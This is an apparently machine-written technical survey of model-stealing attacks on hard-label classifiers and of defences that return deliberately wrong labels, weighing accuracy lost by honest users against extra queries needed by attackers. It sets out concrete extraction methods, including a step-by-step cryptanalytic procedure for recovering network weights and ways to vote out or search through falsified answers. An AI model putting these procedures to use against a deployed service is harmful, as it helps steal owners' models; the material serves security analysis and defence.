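# What honest users lose when a classifier answers wrongly to resist model stealing

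## Hard-label services, model stealing and three ways of answering wrongly

Model stealing, or model extraction, is the copying of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without access to its inner workings. The usual target is a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "normal" or "fraudulent" for a payment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host such models for customers and typically charge by the query, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Some services return a probability for every class. A hard-label service returns only the predicted class, called the hard label.

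A hard-label service answers each query with one name from a short list, so an owner who wants to spoil a copy by altering an answer can only return a different name. Some of those wrong names may reach honest users. The trade-off is between the accuracy those users lose and how much harder the model becomes to copy.

### How an attacker trains a clone

The attacker gathers inputs, sends them to the service, records the label returned for each, and trains a new model on these pairs. The new model is called the clone (many papers write "substitute" or "surrogate"), and the number of queries the attacker can send is the query budget. Attackers often work in rounds. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes a loop in which the attacker labels a small seed set of natural inputs by querying the service, trains the clone on them, uses the clone to synthesise new inputs, queries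 the service once for each, adds the results to the training set, and repeats until the budget runs out.

The success of model stealing depends heavily on which inputs the attacker sends. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), Lee, Edwards and colleagues tried images made of random pixels. The classifier assigned nearly all of them to a single class, so the clone learned to predict that class for every input.

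People copy models mostly because good labels are expensive and queries are cheap. Lee and colleagues reported that image classification then cost around $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries. A competitor could use the clone to run a rival service at lower fees. Someone else might use it to develop adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model err, since an input that fools the clone often fools the original too. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, add that the law protects models as trade secrets, so on their reading an owner has no legal protection once the model has leaked. They collected 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 concern image classifiers, and 38 of the 47 report tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so most of the numbers below come from CIFAR-10.

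A clone can be judged by its accuracy or by its fidelity to the original. Clone accuracy is the share of test inputs that the clone classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which two models give the same label, whether or not it is correct. A rival service needs accuracy, while someone rehearsing an attack cares more about fidelity, because the clone must copy the original's mistakes too.

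Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, show that a clone's accuracy can differ from its fidelity, the share of images on which it agrees with the target. Their target classified 93.61% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Using only the target's labels for CIFAR-10 images, they trained clones of the same architecture that reached 79.35% accuracy after 1,000 queries, 91.91% after 10,000 and 96.67% after 45,000. The last clone was more accurate than the target, probably because it started from weights trained on the much larger ImageNet collection and the target did not. Its fidelity was only 93.50%. It agreed with the target on 98.44% of the images the target classified correctly and 21.13% of those it misclassified.

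A further goal is perfect fidelity on every possible input, which researchers call functional equivalence. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) explains why labels can't reveal more than this. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and picks the highest, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no label. Label-only attacks that try to recover a network's internal parameters so far exist only for modest networks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, demonstrate theirs on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that an event these attacks depend on becomes exponentially harder to observe as networks get deeper. For large models,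 the practical threat is the trained clone. Even a high-fidelity clone isn't interchangeable with the original. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, found that clones with similar fidelity could differ considerably in other properties, including how fairly they treat different groups.

### Finding a boundary with ten questions

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's predicted class changes. For example, a lender's classifier might take an applicant's score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and return "refuse" below a secret threshold and "approve" at or above it. The boundary is then a single point, say 0.37.

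An attacker can use binary search to narrow down the threshold. A query at 0.5 returns "approve", so the threshold is at most 0.5. A query at 0.25 returns "refuse", so the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A query at 0.375 returns "approve", which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.375. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so after ten queries its width is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, of the original.

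Random queries are far less efficient. If the attacker sends *n* scores drawn uniformly at random, the closest scores below and above the threshold are each about 1/*n* away on average, leaving a gap of about 2/*n*. Shrinking that gap to 1/1024 takes about 2,000 queries. In general, locating the threshold to within a width ε takes log₂(1/ε) well-chosen queries or about 2/ε random ones.

A single false answer can also mislead a binary search. If the service had falsely returned "refuse" at 0.5, the attacker would have moved to the upper half, received a truthful "approve" every time after that, and settled on a threshold of 0.5. A careful attacker can guard against this by asking more questions, and the number needed depends on how the service chooses which answers to falsify. An honest applicant with a score of 0.5 would get the same false refusal.

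For photographs, the boundary is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions. Binary search along the line between a cat picture and a dog picture still finds one point on that surface with few queries, but copying the whole surface takes a great many points.

### What the attacker loses without probabilities

Much of the early work on defence distorted the probabilities but left the predicted class alone. Lee and colleagues added a final layer that distorts the returned probabilities to mislead a clone in training, but nearly always keeps the same top class. On CIFAR-10, they tested the layer against attackers who knew about it. Attackers who built the same layer into the clone, changed the training objective or tried to undo the distortion got clones that agreed with the original on 10% to 22% of inputs. An attacker who ignored the probabilities and trained on the top class alone got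 78%, but needed four times as many queries as one with undistorted probabilities (19,200 against 4,800). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the difference in queries was larger. Training on 300 images with probabilities gave 97% agreement, while training on 19,200 images with labels gave 96%.

A hard-label service already withholds probabilities from its users by design, so a defence that only distorts probabilities and preserves the label changes nothing the attacker receives. *FlowGuard* (2026) likewise notes that Lee's method and two later ones need a service that returns probabilities and don't prevent extraction from hard labels. Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, divide defences into accuracy-preserving ones, which keep the top class, and accuracy-constrained ones, which may change it within a limit on lost accuracy. They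 count returning only the label as accuracy-preserving. An owner who already does this has only accuracy-constrained defences left to add.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and every one that compared clones trained on labels with clones trained on probabilities found that probabilities gave the better clone. The size of the gap varies. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, made their queries with an image generator trained either on drawings of random shapes or on photographs from unrelated classes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, first trained the clone on 200,000 pictures from a commercial-style image generator, then refined it with the service's answers.

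| Experiment | Target accuracy | Clone from labels | Clone from probabilities | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, random shapes | 95.6% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 8 million (labels), 20 million (probabilities) |
| Sanyal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, unrelated photographs | 95.6% | 92.1% | 94.0% | 8 million (labels), 20 million (probabilities) |
| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 81.5% | 88.8% | 5,000 |
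| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 60.5% | 72.3% | 150,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 64.6% | 46.0% | 58.5% | 200,000 |

Both sets of figures are confounded. The 2022 comparison gave the clone with probabilities two and a half times as many queries, so part of its lead may come from the larger budget. In the 2025 work the budgets match, and the gap runs from 7 points with ten classes to more than 12 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes. But Shi and colleagues also report that their CIFAR-10 clone reached 80.6% accuracy before it had sent any queries, so the 5,000 labels added very little, and the clone's accuracy there depends mostly on image generators. On CIFAR-100 the clone started at 45.5%, and the labels contributed more.

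The attacker's data can matter more than whether the service returns probabilities or only labels. When Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber gave a label-only attacker 45,000 queries against the target described earlier, a smaller clone reached 95.3% with images from the target's own collection, 89.4% with images from a related one and 77.1% with generated images. Hiding probabilities slows the attacker and lowers the clone's quality somewhat, but an attacker with suitable data still ends up with a good clone, which is why some owners consider returning wrong labels.

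### Three ways of answering wrongly

**Label flipping** replaces the model's label with another one, at random or by a rule. The owner hopes that the clone will learn the errors, though an attacker may be able to use methods for learning from noisy labels, which are older than model stealing. Random flipping gives every answer the same small chance of being false, so it affects all honest users equally. A common rule is to flip only near the decision boundary, where labels are most useful to an attacker. The errors then fall on borderline cases, such as a loan applicant who has only just qualified, and these may be the people to whom the answer matters most.

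**Misinformation** means deliberately giving false labels to queries that the service judges suspicious, usually because the input is out-of-distribution. An input is out-of-distribution if it does not resemble the data the service was built for, and in-distribution if it does. The owner hopes that attackers, who often lack the right kind of data, will collect mostly false labels while honest users hardly ever see one. Honest users are at risk when their inputs are unusual, such as a photograph taken in bad light or a medical scan from an unfamiliar machine. Wu and colleagues object that the method relies on strong assumptions about how attackers behave, and that an attacker who matches the ordinary pattern of queries will evade detection while the detector raises false alarms.

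A **watermark** is a secret pattern of wrong answers that a clone learns from the service. The service returns false labels on a small set of inputs known only to the owner, who can later send those inputs to a suspect model and see whether it repeats the errors. Wu and colleagues point out that this helps only after the theft, and only if the owner can get access to the stolen model. The few honest users whose queries fall in the secret set get wrong answers and have no way of knowing it.

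### Reading the measures together

Benign accuracy is the share of honest users' queries that the service answers correctly with its defence on. The altered-answer rate is the share of honest queries whose returned label differs from the undefended model's label. The two measures differ because the undefended model makes mistakes, and changing a label can correct one. When a service returns probabilities, researchers often report a distance between the original and altered vectors, as *DivQAT* (2025) does. For bare labels, that distance, summed over the classes, is 0 if the label stays the same and 2 if it changes, so its average is twice the altered-answer rate.

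The query multiplier is how many times more queries an attacker needs to build a clone of the same quality when the defence is on. It has to compare the queries needed rather than papers' query budgets. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues warn that a budget is only an upper limit, because a clone may stop improving long before the budget is used up.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes queries or training in response. The numbers below are invented. They describe a two-class service and an attacker who gets a 91% accurate clone from 10,000 queries when there is no defence.

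| Defence | Benign accuracy | Altered-answer rate | Clone accuracy at 10,000 queries | Query multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0% | 91% | 1 |
| Random flipping | 90.5% | 5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Flipping near the boundary | 94.0% | 5% | 88% | 2 |
| Misinformation, naive attacker | 94.2% | 1% | 70% | over 20 |
| Misinformation, adaptive attacker | 94.2% | 1% | 90% | 1.3 |

Suppose a service receives 10,000 honest queries. Random flipping changes 500 answers, of which 475 were right and 25 were wrong, for a net loss of 450 correct answers, or 4.5 points of accuracy. Flipping near the boundary also changes 500 answers, but the model has low confidence on those inputs and only 300 of the answers were right. The flips make those 300 wrong and correct the other 200, so benign accuracy falls by one point. Benign accuracy alone therefore understates the harm to honest users, since 300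 queries got a wrong answer that the undefended service would have answered correctly.

An attacker whose clone reaches only 88% accuracy can make up the loss by buying another 10,000 queries, because the multiplier is 2. Those queries would cost $10 to $100 at the prices Lee and colleagues quoted in 2018. With misinformation, honest users lose 0.8 points whether or not the attacker adapts, but the multiplier drops from over 20 to 1.3 if it does.

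## Whether a decision boundary can be hidden without wrong answers

Honest users lose some correct answers under every defence in the invented table. A short argument from definitions explains why and shows an owner where to look for exceptions.

### A clone inherits the quality of the answers

Let *f* be the owner's model, *g* the service with its defence on, and *a* the altered-answer rate. An attacker trains a clone *h* on the answers of *g*, and the clone ends up disagreeing with *g* on a share *e* of honest traffic. It then disagrees with *f* on at most *a* + *e* of that traffic. The proof takes two lines, with P for the share of honest queries:

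If h(x) ≠ f(x), then h(x) ≠ g(x) or g(x) ≠ f(x).

So P(h ≠ f) ≤ P(h ≠ g) + P(g ≠ f) = e + a.

If *a* is zero, *g* and *f* give the same label to every honest query. An attacker who sends honest-looking inputs therefore learns *f* from the same labels that an undefended service would return.

The CIFAR-10 clone agreed with its target on 93.50% of test images, so its *e* was 6.5%. If the owner had altered 1% of answers and the clone had matched the altered service equally well, the clone would have disagreed with *f* on at most 7.5% of images. To make that attacker's clone disagree with *f* on 20% of images, the owner would have to alter at least 13.5% of honest answers.

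The same reasoning works for accuracy. Wherever the clone errs, either the service errs too or the clone differs from the service, so the clone's accuracy is at least benign accuracy minus *e*, the rate at which the two differ. This bound does not depend on the original model. An attacker who copies the service closely therefore gets roughly the accuracy that honest users get.

The bound is only an upper limit. If the service flips 5% of labels at random, a clone that has recovered *f* perfectly still disagrees with the service on 5% of answers. The formula allows this clone to disagree with *f* on 10% of answers, when the real figure is zero. The bound also doesn't show how many queries the attacker needs to make *e* small, and it applies only to honest traffic, and owners have tried to exploit both gaps.

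### Four ways around the bound

Misinformation would keep *a* at zero if the owner altered answers only in regions where no honest query falls. The owner would have to recognise those regions, and the attacker would have to lack honest-looking inputs. Misinformation can therefore stop someone who queries with noise, drawings or unrelated photographs. These attackers are worth stopping. In an undefended test, Sanyal and colleagues copied a CIFAR-100 classifier that was 78.52% accurate. Their clone reached 72.83% with queries built from CIFAR-10 photographs, which show other classes, and 43.56% with queries built from drawings of shapes.

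An attacker whose pictures resemble those of honest users gets true labels. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such attackers are becoming more common, because owners train modern models on large and varied public data and attackers may have similar collections. Honest users also avoid wrong answers entirely only if the detector never mistakes an unusual honest input for an attacker's.

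The owner could also send false labels only to attackers' accounts, so that honest users lose nothing. To do this, the owner has to identify those accounts by their query volume or pattern, and new accounts must be hard for attackers to open. This method could catch a single customer sending the 8 million queries that Sanyal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. It can't catch an attacker who spreads honest-looking queries over many accounts at an ordinary rate, so that attacker would get the same answers as honest users.

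Giving each account its own set of false labels doesn't help much either. Suppose each account gets a false label 5% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who sends the same input from three accounts and takes the majority answer gets a false label about 0.7% of the time, while an honest customer with one account still gets one 5% of the time.

Owners can also treat accounts differently without changing the answers. Zhao and colleagues describe access limits and proof-of-work, which makes the customer's computer do a calculation to get an answer. These measures keep *a* at zero and make a small *e* harder to reach. Zhao and colleagues consider them a good first line of defence that works best alongside others, such as altered outputs.

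The third idea is to make *g* hard to learn, so that *e* stays large even for an attacker with perfect data. But *f* disagrees with *g* on only a share *a* of honest queries, so if the attacker trains models of the same type as *f*, at least one candidate, *f* itself, fits the answers almost perfectly. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, recall a standard result from learning theory about a learner that picks the candidate that disagrees least with its training labels. Given enough examples, and ignoring computing time, its error gets arbitrarily close to that of the best candidate. Here, that brings *e* down to about *a*, so the clone disagrees with *f* on at most about 2*a* of honest queries, or 2% if the owner alters 1% of honest answers.

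The attacker's limited budget or computing power can still protect the owner. The owner found *f* by training on labelled examples, which suggests that the task can be learned from labels, although the owner may have had far more of them. A few well-placed false labels might also confuse one particular training method, but an attacker can avoid this by switching methods.

*MISLEADER* describes a service designed to be hard to clone. Cheng and colleagues train a replacement for the owner's model against a simulated attacker. They crop, flip and recolour the owner's training images to imitate an attacker's queries, and train a clone on the replacement's answers to them. They then adjust the replacement so that it stays close to the original model on honest users' images while the clone matches it poorly. A weight λ sets how much the second aim counts relative to the first. The deployed service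 averages the outputs of several such replacements with different architectures.

The stated objective is the agreement between service and original on honest data, minus λ times the agreement between clone and original on the attacker's data. Suppose the attacker's data look just like honest data, the service's label differs from the original's on a fraction *a* of inputs, and the clone's differs from the service's on a fraction *e*. The first agreement is then 1 − *a* and the second is at least 1 − *a* − *e*, so the objective is at most (1 − λ)(1 − *a*) + λ*e*. For any λ below 1, altering an honest answer lowers this limit unless it also makes the service harder to learn, so any benefit against an attacker with good data has to come from raising *e*. The method is also more doubtful for hard-label services, because its simulated attacker trains on full probabilities, while a real attacker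 would receive only labels.

The last option is to alter only answers that were already wrong. Replacing one wrong label with another leaves benign accuracy unchanged, and on hard tasks there are many wrong answers to alter. The CIFAR-100 classifier above was wrong on more than a fifth of its test images. But the owner has to know which answers are wrong, and an owner who knew that would return the right ones. In practice the owner can only guess from the model's low confidence, and will change some correct answers to wrong ones. If there are only two classes, changing a wrong answer corrects it for both honest users and the attacker.

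Changing answers that were already wrong hinders an attacker who wants fidelity, though perhaps only a little, because ordinary clones, like the CIFAR-10 one, copy few of the original's mistakes anyway. It hardly affects a competitor who wants an accurate rival service, because benign accuracy stays the same and the clone's accuracy can fall below it by at most *e*.

### Recovering exact weights from labels

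Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish an attacker who wants a free substitute for the same task from one who wants the model's parameters, the weights and other numbers it learned in training. To build a substitute, an attacker needs to know the decision boundary only where honest inputs lie. Recovering the parameters from hard labels takes extremely precise measurements of the boundary, often at inputs no honest user would send.

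*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented an early method whose computing time grew exponentially, and which was tested on at most four neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) then presented a method whose queries and computing time grow only polynomially with the network's size. It applies to fully connected networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged.

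Such a network is linear in any region where no neuron switches on or off, so the decision boundary is flat there. It bends where it crosses the surface on which some neuron switches. The attack finds these bends and works out the neurons from them, one layer at a time:

1. Take two random inputs with different labels and use binary search on the line between them to find a boundary point.
2. Find a second boundary point nearby and follow the line through both until the boundary turns away. That is a bend.
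3. Measure the direction the boundary faces on each side of the bend, with about one binary search for every dimension of the input.
4. Intersect the two flat pieces. The intersection lies in the neuron's switching surface, and combining it with another from the same neuron gives the neuron's weights up to a scale factor.
5. Decide on which side the neuron is active. Moving along the boundary, the next bend caused by a later layer usually comes sooner on the active side, so the attacker takes a vote over many bends.

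Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, and recovered the weights, usually to 18 bits of precision or more. The experiment was a proof of concept, and the network was a weak classifier with 52% test accuracy. They calculated the boundary's direction from the network's internals instead of by querying, did not count the time needed to group bends by neuron, and assumed when attacking each layer that they had recovered the previous ones perfectly.

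Later work has filled some of these gaps. Chen and colleagues made the grouping step faster by several orders of magnitude. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* deals with neurons that are almost always active. An attacker may never find a bend for such a neuron, and leaving the neuron out causes errors in every later layer. The paper proposes using bends from the next layer to recover a network that gives the same labels as long as the neuron stays active. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports the first complete attack on trained deep networks that uses labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs, but this doesn't measure agreement on the images the networks were trained to classify.

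None of these results shows how well the attack works when a service sometimes returns false labels. Carlini and colleagues assume that every label is the model's true output, and they report no experiments with altered labels. They handle their own numerical errors by checking groups of bends against each other and by voting. According to the later end-to-end work, noise in the attacker's estimates can produce a false bend that looks real, and an attacker without high precision can't reliably follow the boundary past a bend. This suggests that false labels would hinder the attack, but it is an inference from a different kind of error.

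A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so measuring the boundary's direction at one point takes about 3,071 binary searches. At 40 queries each, that is about 123,000 queries. If the service flips 1% of labels at random, false labels will spoil about a third of the searches. The attacker can correct for this by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. If the service always gives the same answer to the same input, the attacker can instead query several points very close together. Random flipping therefore slows the attack, but it also flips 1% of honest users' answers.

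An owner could instead alter answers only in a very thin layer along the boundary. If one honest query in a million falls inside that layer, honest users lose almost nothing, while every accurate binary search for the boundary ends there. The alteration has to be irregular. If the owner only adds a fixed bonus to one class's score, the boundary moves but still bends at the same neurons, so an attacker can recover the same hidden weights.

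A service can make stealing a model harder without giving wrong answers. Carlini and colleagues let the attacker send any real numbers as input. Their network was trained on pixel values between 0 and 1, but they started their tests of the voting step from random points with values between −5 and 5. A service that classifies photographs could reject values outside the normal range and round the rest to the 256 levels of a standard image file, without changing its answer to any ordinary photograph. An attacker might find a way to work within those limits, but Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

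Another defence, TraintoDefend, changes the network itself by giving neurons similar weights. Its designers reported that existing attacks did not succeed within 48 hours. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) questions whether similar weights guarantee security and presents an attack on the defence.

An owner may well be able to protect a classifier's exact weights with almost no harm to honest users. But an attacker can send it inputs that look like honest queries and train an approximate copy on the answers.

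### Why some call theft inevitable and others call defence free

Sanyal and colleagues cite Chandrasekaran and colleagues as saying that "model extraction is inevitable", even with hard labels and randomised answers. They add that any reasonably accurate model will always leak enough to be copied. The 2019 paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues is more cautious. Its theorem covers services that give the true label more than half the time at every input, so an attacker can recover that label by repeating queries. It assumes that the attacker can choose any input and already has an efficient way to learn that type of model. From this and their experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that an owner "might have to" sacrifice accuracy to prevent theft, but they leave the question open for further work. They also say that the analysis is very complicated for deep networks.

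Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang made the opposite claim in 2014 for their defence of linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and labels the input by the sign of the sum. Their service learns a distribution of accurate classifiers and draws a new one for every query. Inputs far from the boundary nearly always get the same label, while the labels of inputs close to it vary between queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the designers found no notable loss of accuracy, and that on 15 datasets the attacker's error was typically about ten times larger.

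Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this defence stopped efficient attacks, which construct queries very close to the boundary. About half the answers to those queries were false, so taking a majority vote didn't help. The defence failed against a much cruder attack that sends random inputs from all directions, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1), and adds up the results. The randomly drawn classifiers centre on the true one, so their errors largely cancel and the sum points roughly along the true weights.

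The crude attack needed at most 10,000 queries to get within a distance of about 0.1 of the true weights, with both sets of weights scaled to length 1, and about 10 million to get within 0.001. At the price of $0.0001 per query that Chandrasekaran and colleagues took from Amazon, those attacks would cost at most $1 and about $1,000. Against an undefended classifier with 64 inputs, an efficient attack got within 0.0001 after 900 queries, for 9 cents. The defence therefore made precise weights expensive to steal but left a rough copy cheap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also point out that distance between weights is an imperfect guide to accuracy.

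Claims that theft is inevitable and claims that a defence can work without loss to honest users assume different attackers. The first kind assumes an attacker who can choose the inputs and the learning method and keep paying for queries. The 2014 defence worked without loss to honest users against attackers who concentrated their queries near the boundary, and *MISLEADER* trains against a simulated attacker whose queries are altered copies of the owner's own images. An owner who claims such a defence against every attacker would have to explain why *e* stays large for one with honest-looking inputs, a free choice of method and money for more queries.

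## How many extra queries random wrong answers cost an attacker

The loss to honest users is easiest to estimate for random flipping, because a service that flips each label with probability *r* has an altered-answer rate of about *r*. An attacker with enough queries can still build a good clone, so flipping helps the owner only by increasing the number of queries needed for each improvement.

### Voting away the false answers

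Chandrasekaran and colleagues calculated a ceiling on that cost. Take any attack that constructs its own inputs and copies an undefended model with *q* queries, failing with probability at most δ. Now suppose the owner adds a defence that answers each input wrongly with probability at most *r*, where *r* is below one half. By their Proposition 1, an attacker can reach the same quality, failing with probability at most 2δ, with this many queries:

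q × 8/(1 − 2r)² × ln(q/δ)

In the proof, the attacker runs the original attack unchanged, except that it sends each input *R* times and keeps the most common answer. Each answer is right with probability at least 1 − *r*, so the true label tends to win this vote. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that a vote gives the wrong label is at most exp(−*R*(1 − 2*r*)²/8), which equals δ/*q* when *R* is 8 ln(*q*/δ)/(1 − 2*r*)². The attack takes *q* votes, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. The original attack can also fail on its own with probability at most δ, so the total chance of failure is at most 2δ.

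Suppose an attack needs 900 queries, the service flips 5% of its answers, and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of any wrong vote. The formula gives 113 repeats of each query, or about 101,000 queries. Calculating the probability directly shows that 11 repeats, or 9,900 queries, are enough. A vote then fails only if six or more of the 11 answers are false, which happens about six times in a million, so the risk over 900 votes is about 0.5%. Proposition 1 is an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, so an owner can't count the factor of 113 as protection.

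Voting also works when a service with many classes is wrong more than half the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that when false answers are spread evenly over the other classes, they rarely outvote the true one. With ten classes and 60% false answers, the true label comes up 40% of the time and each of the other nine less than 7% of the time.

### Searching without repeats

Better algorithms remove the logarithm from the formula. Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, avoid repeated questions by keeping a probability for every possible position of the boundary. Each time, the attacker queries the point that splits the total probability in half, then multiplies the probability of every position that agrees with the answer by 2(1 − *r*) and of every other position by 2*r*.

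This method can correct the search for the lender's secret threshold of 0.37 after a single false "refuse" at 0.5 sends it into the wrong half of the range. If the service flips 10% of its answers, the false answer leaves a probability of 0.1 that the threshold is in the lower half and 0.9 that it is in the upper half. The next query, at about 0.72, gets a truthful "approve", which raises the lower half's probability to 0.18. Two more truthful answers raise it to 0.32 and then 0.58, so the search moves back towards the true threshold.

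For a linear classifier with *d* inputs, Chen and colleagues' method, dimension coupling, splits the problem into *d* − 1 searches of this kind, each for an angle in a plane, and combines the results. The number of queries grows in proportion to *d*(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)), where ε is the distance allowed between the clone's weights and the true ones. At a fixed flip rate, the noise therefore multiplies the number of queries by a constant, however precise the copy has to be.

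### What each flip rate costs honest users

The part of Proposition 1 that depends on the flip rate *r* is 1/(1 − 2*r*)². The table compares it with the benign accuracy of a two-class model that is 95% accurate without a defence. A flip makes a right answer wrong and a wrong answer right, so benign accuracy becomes 0.95(1 − *r*) + 0.05*r* = 0.95 − 0.9*r*.

| Flip rate | Leading factor 1/(1 − 2r)² | Minimum multiplier for a perfect binary search | Benign accuracy | Points lost |
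|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 1.09 | 94.1% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.40 | 90.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.88 | 86.0% | 9.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 | 72.5% | 22.5 |
| 40% | 25 | 34 | 59.0% | 36.0 |

The leading factor shows how the number of queries grows, but it isn't a query multiplier. The third column comes from information theory. A truthful answer to a question that splits the possibilities in half carries one bit, but an answer that is false with probability *r* carries only 1 − H(*r*) bits, where H(*r*) = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*). A search that gained a full bit from every query before the defence therefore needs at least 1/(1 − H(*r*)) times as many queries afterwards, and good search methods for noisy answers come close to that minimum.

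On either measure, honest users lose a lot of accuracy for a small delay to the attacker. To double the attacker's queries, the owner has to flip about 11% of answers by the information limit, or about 15% by the leading factor. This lowers accuracy for honest users by 10 to 13 percentage points. For the 64-input classifier that an attacker could copy for 9 cents, doubling the queries raises the cost to 18 cents.

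### Copying linear classifiers through the noise

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers, which they call halfspaces. An attack that cost $0.09 copied a classifier of handwritten digits to within 0.0001 using 900 queries. When the service flipped 40% of its answers at random, an equally precise attack took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65. The attacks on noisy services took between 1 and 20 minutes.

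The two figures come from different algorithms, so their ratio of about 41 doesn't isolate the effect of noise on the number of queries. The method that used 900 queries tracks the classifiers still consistent with every answer. A single false answer can make it discard the true classifier, so the attackers switched to dimension coupling for the noisy service.

Other numbers in the paper allow a fairer comparison. On the digits, an older line-search attack needed 1,879 queries, 2.62 times as many as dimension coupling needed to get within 0.01 without noise. Dimension coupling therefore needed about 717. Getting from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires halving the error between six and seven more times in each of 63 searches, which adds about 420 queries, for a total of roughly 1,140. On this estimate, a 40% flip rate multiplied the queries by about 32, close to the 34 in the table.

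The better algorithm saved the attacker many queries. With the 900-query method and majority votes, the attacker would have had to repeat each input about 440 times, for a total of roughly 400,000 queries costing $40. Even $40 is small compared with the harm to honest users, who would see the model's accuracy fall from 95% to 59%.

An attacker using dimension coupling must know the flip rate in advance. If the service decides randomly and independently whether to flip each answer, the attacker can estimate the rate by sending one input a few hundred times and counting how often the rarer answer comes back. The method also requires a linear target and inputs that the attacker constructs, so measuring the effect of flips on trained neural networks requires experiments on those networks.

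### When the same input always gets the same answer

Majority voting works only if the service decides at random, separately for each query, whether to answer wrongly. The owner can instead, for example, run each input through a secret scrambling function and flip the label whenever the result falls in the lowest 5% of the function's range. The same input then gets the same answer every time, from every account, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information.

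Learning theorists call this persistent noise. In *Learning with queries corrupted by classification noise*, Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman describe it as the stricter model for a learner, because their analysis relies on independent errors and persistence restricts that independence. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) still shows how to learn decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests, from a service that decides once for each input whether to flip its label.

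An attacker can still learn the model because the flips on different inputs are independent. At a 5% flip rate, an attacker who labels 10,000 different photographs gets about 500 false labels, whether the classifier decides each flip anew for every query or fixes it for each photograph. The remaining labels match the owner's model, and a learner without the secret function can't find a pattern in the false ones.

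For a linear classifier, the number of extra queries can be calculated. Suppose the attacker averages labelled random inputs, as in the crude attack on the 2014 defence. With true labels, the average points along the true weights, plus random scatter that shrinks as the sample grows. Flipping each label with probability *r* multiplies the part along the weights by 1 − 2*r*. The scatter at right angles to the weights stays the same size, because an input's sideways part is equally likely to point either way whatever its label. The attacker therefore needs 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many inputs to get back the same ratio of signal to scatter. This number is the same whether the flips are fixed for each input or drawn afresh for each query, since the attacker never repeats an input.

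An attacker who wants to know one particular label can query nearby inputs. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) uses smoothed labels, which are the service's answers at random points near the input. If the service always gives the same answer to the same input but chooses which answers to flip independently, repeated smoothed labels expose the true answer, just as repeated queries do when the service makes a new random choice each time. The owner could respond by flipping whole neighbourhoods together. According to the paper, this can work locally, because if the noise can corrupt the area around one point arbitrarily, even an infinite number of queries there may not reveal the exact weights.

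However, an owner who falsifies only a small share of answers can't corrupt the surroundings of most inputs. In the same analysis, if an example is drawn at random from those with the rarer of two labels, then with probability at least two thirds the noise around it is at most on the order of the overall error rate divided by the share of inputs with that label. If 1% of answers are false and 20% of inputs have the rarer label, the bound is on the order of 5%, and an attacker can remove that much noise by taking a majority vote over nearby queries.

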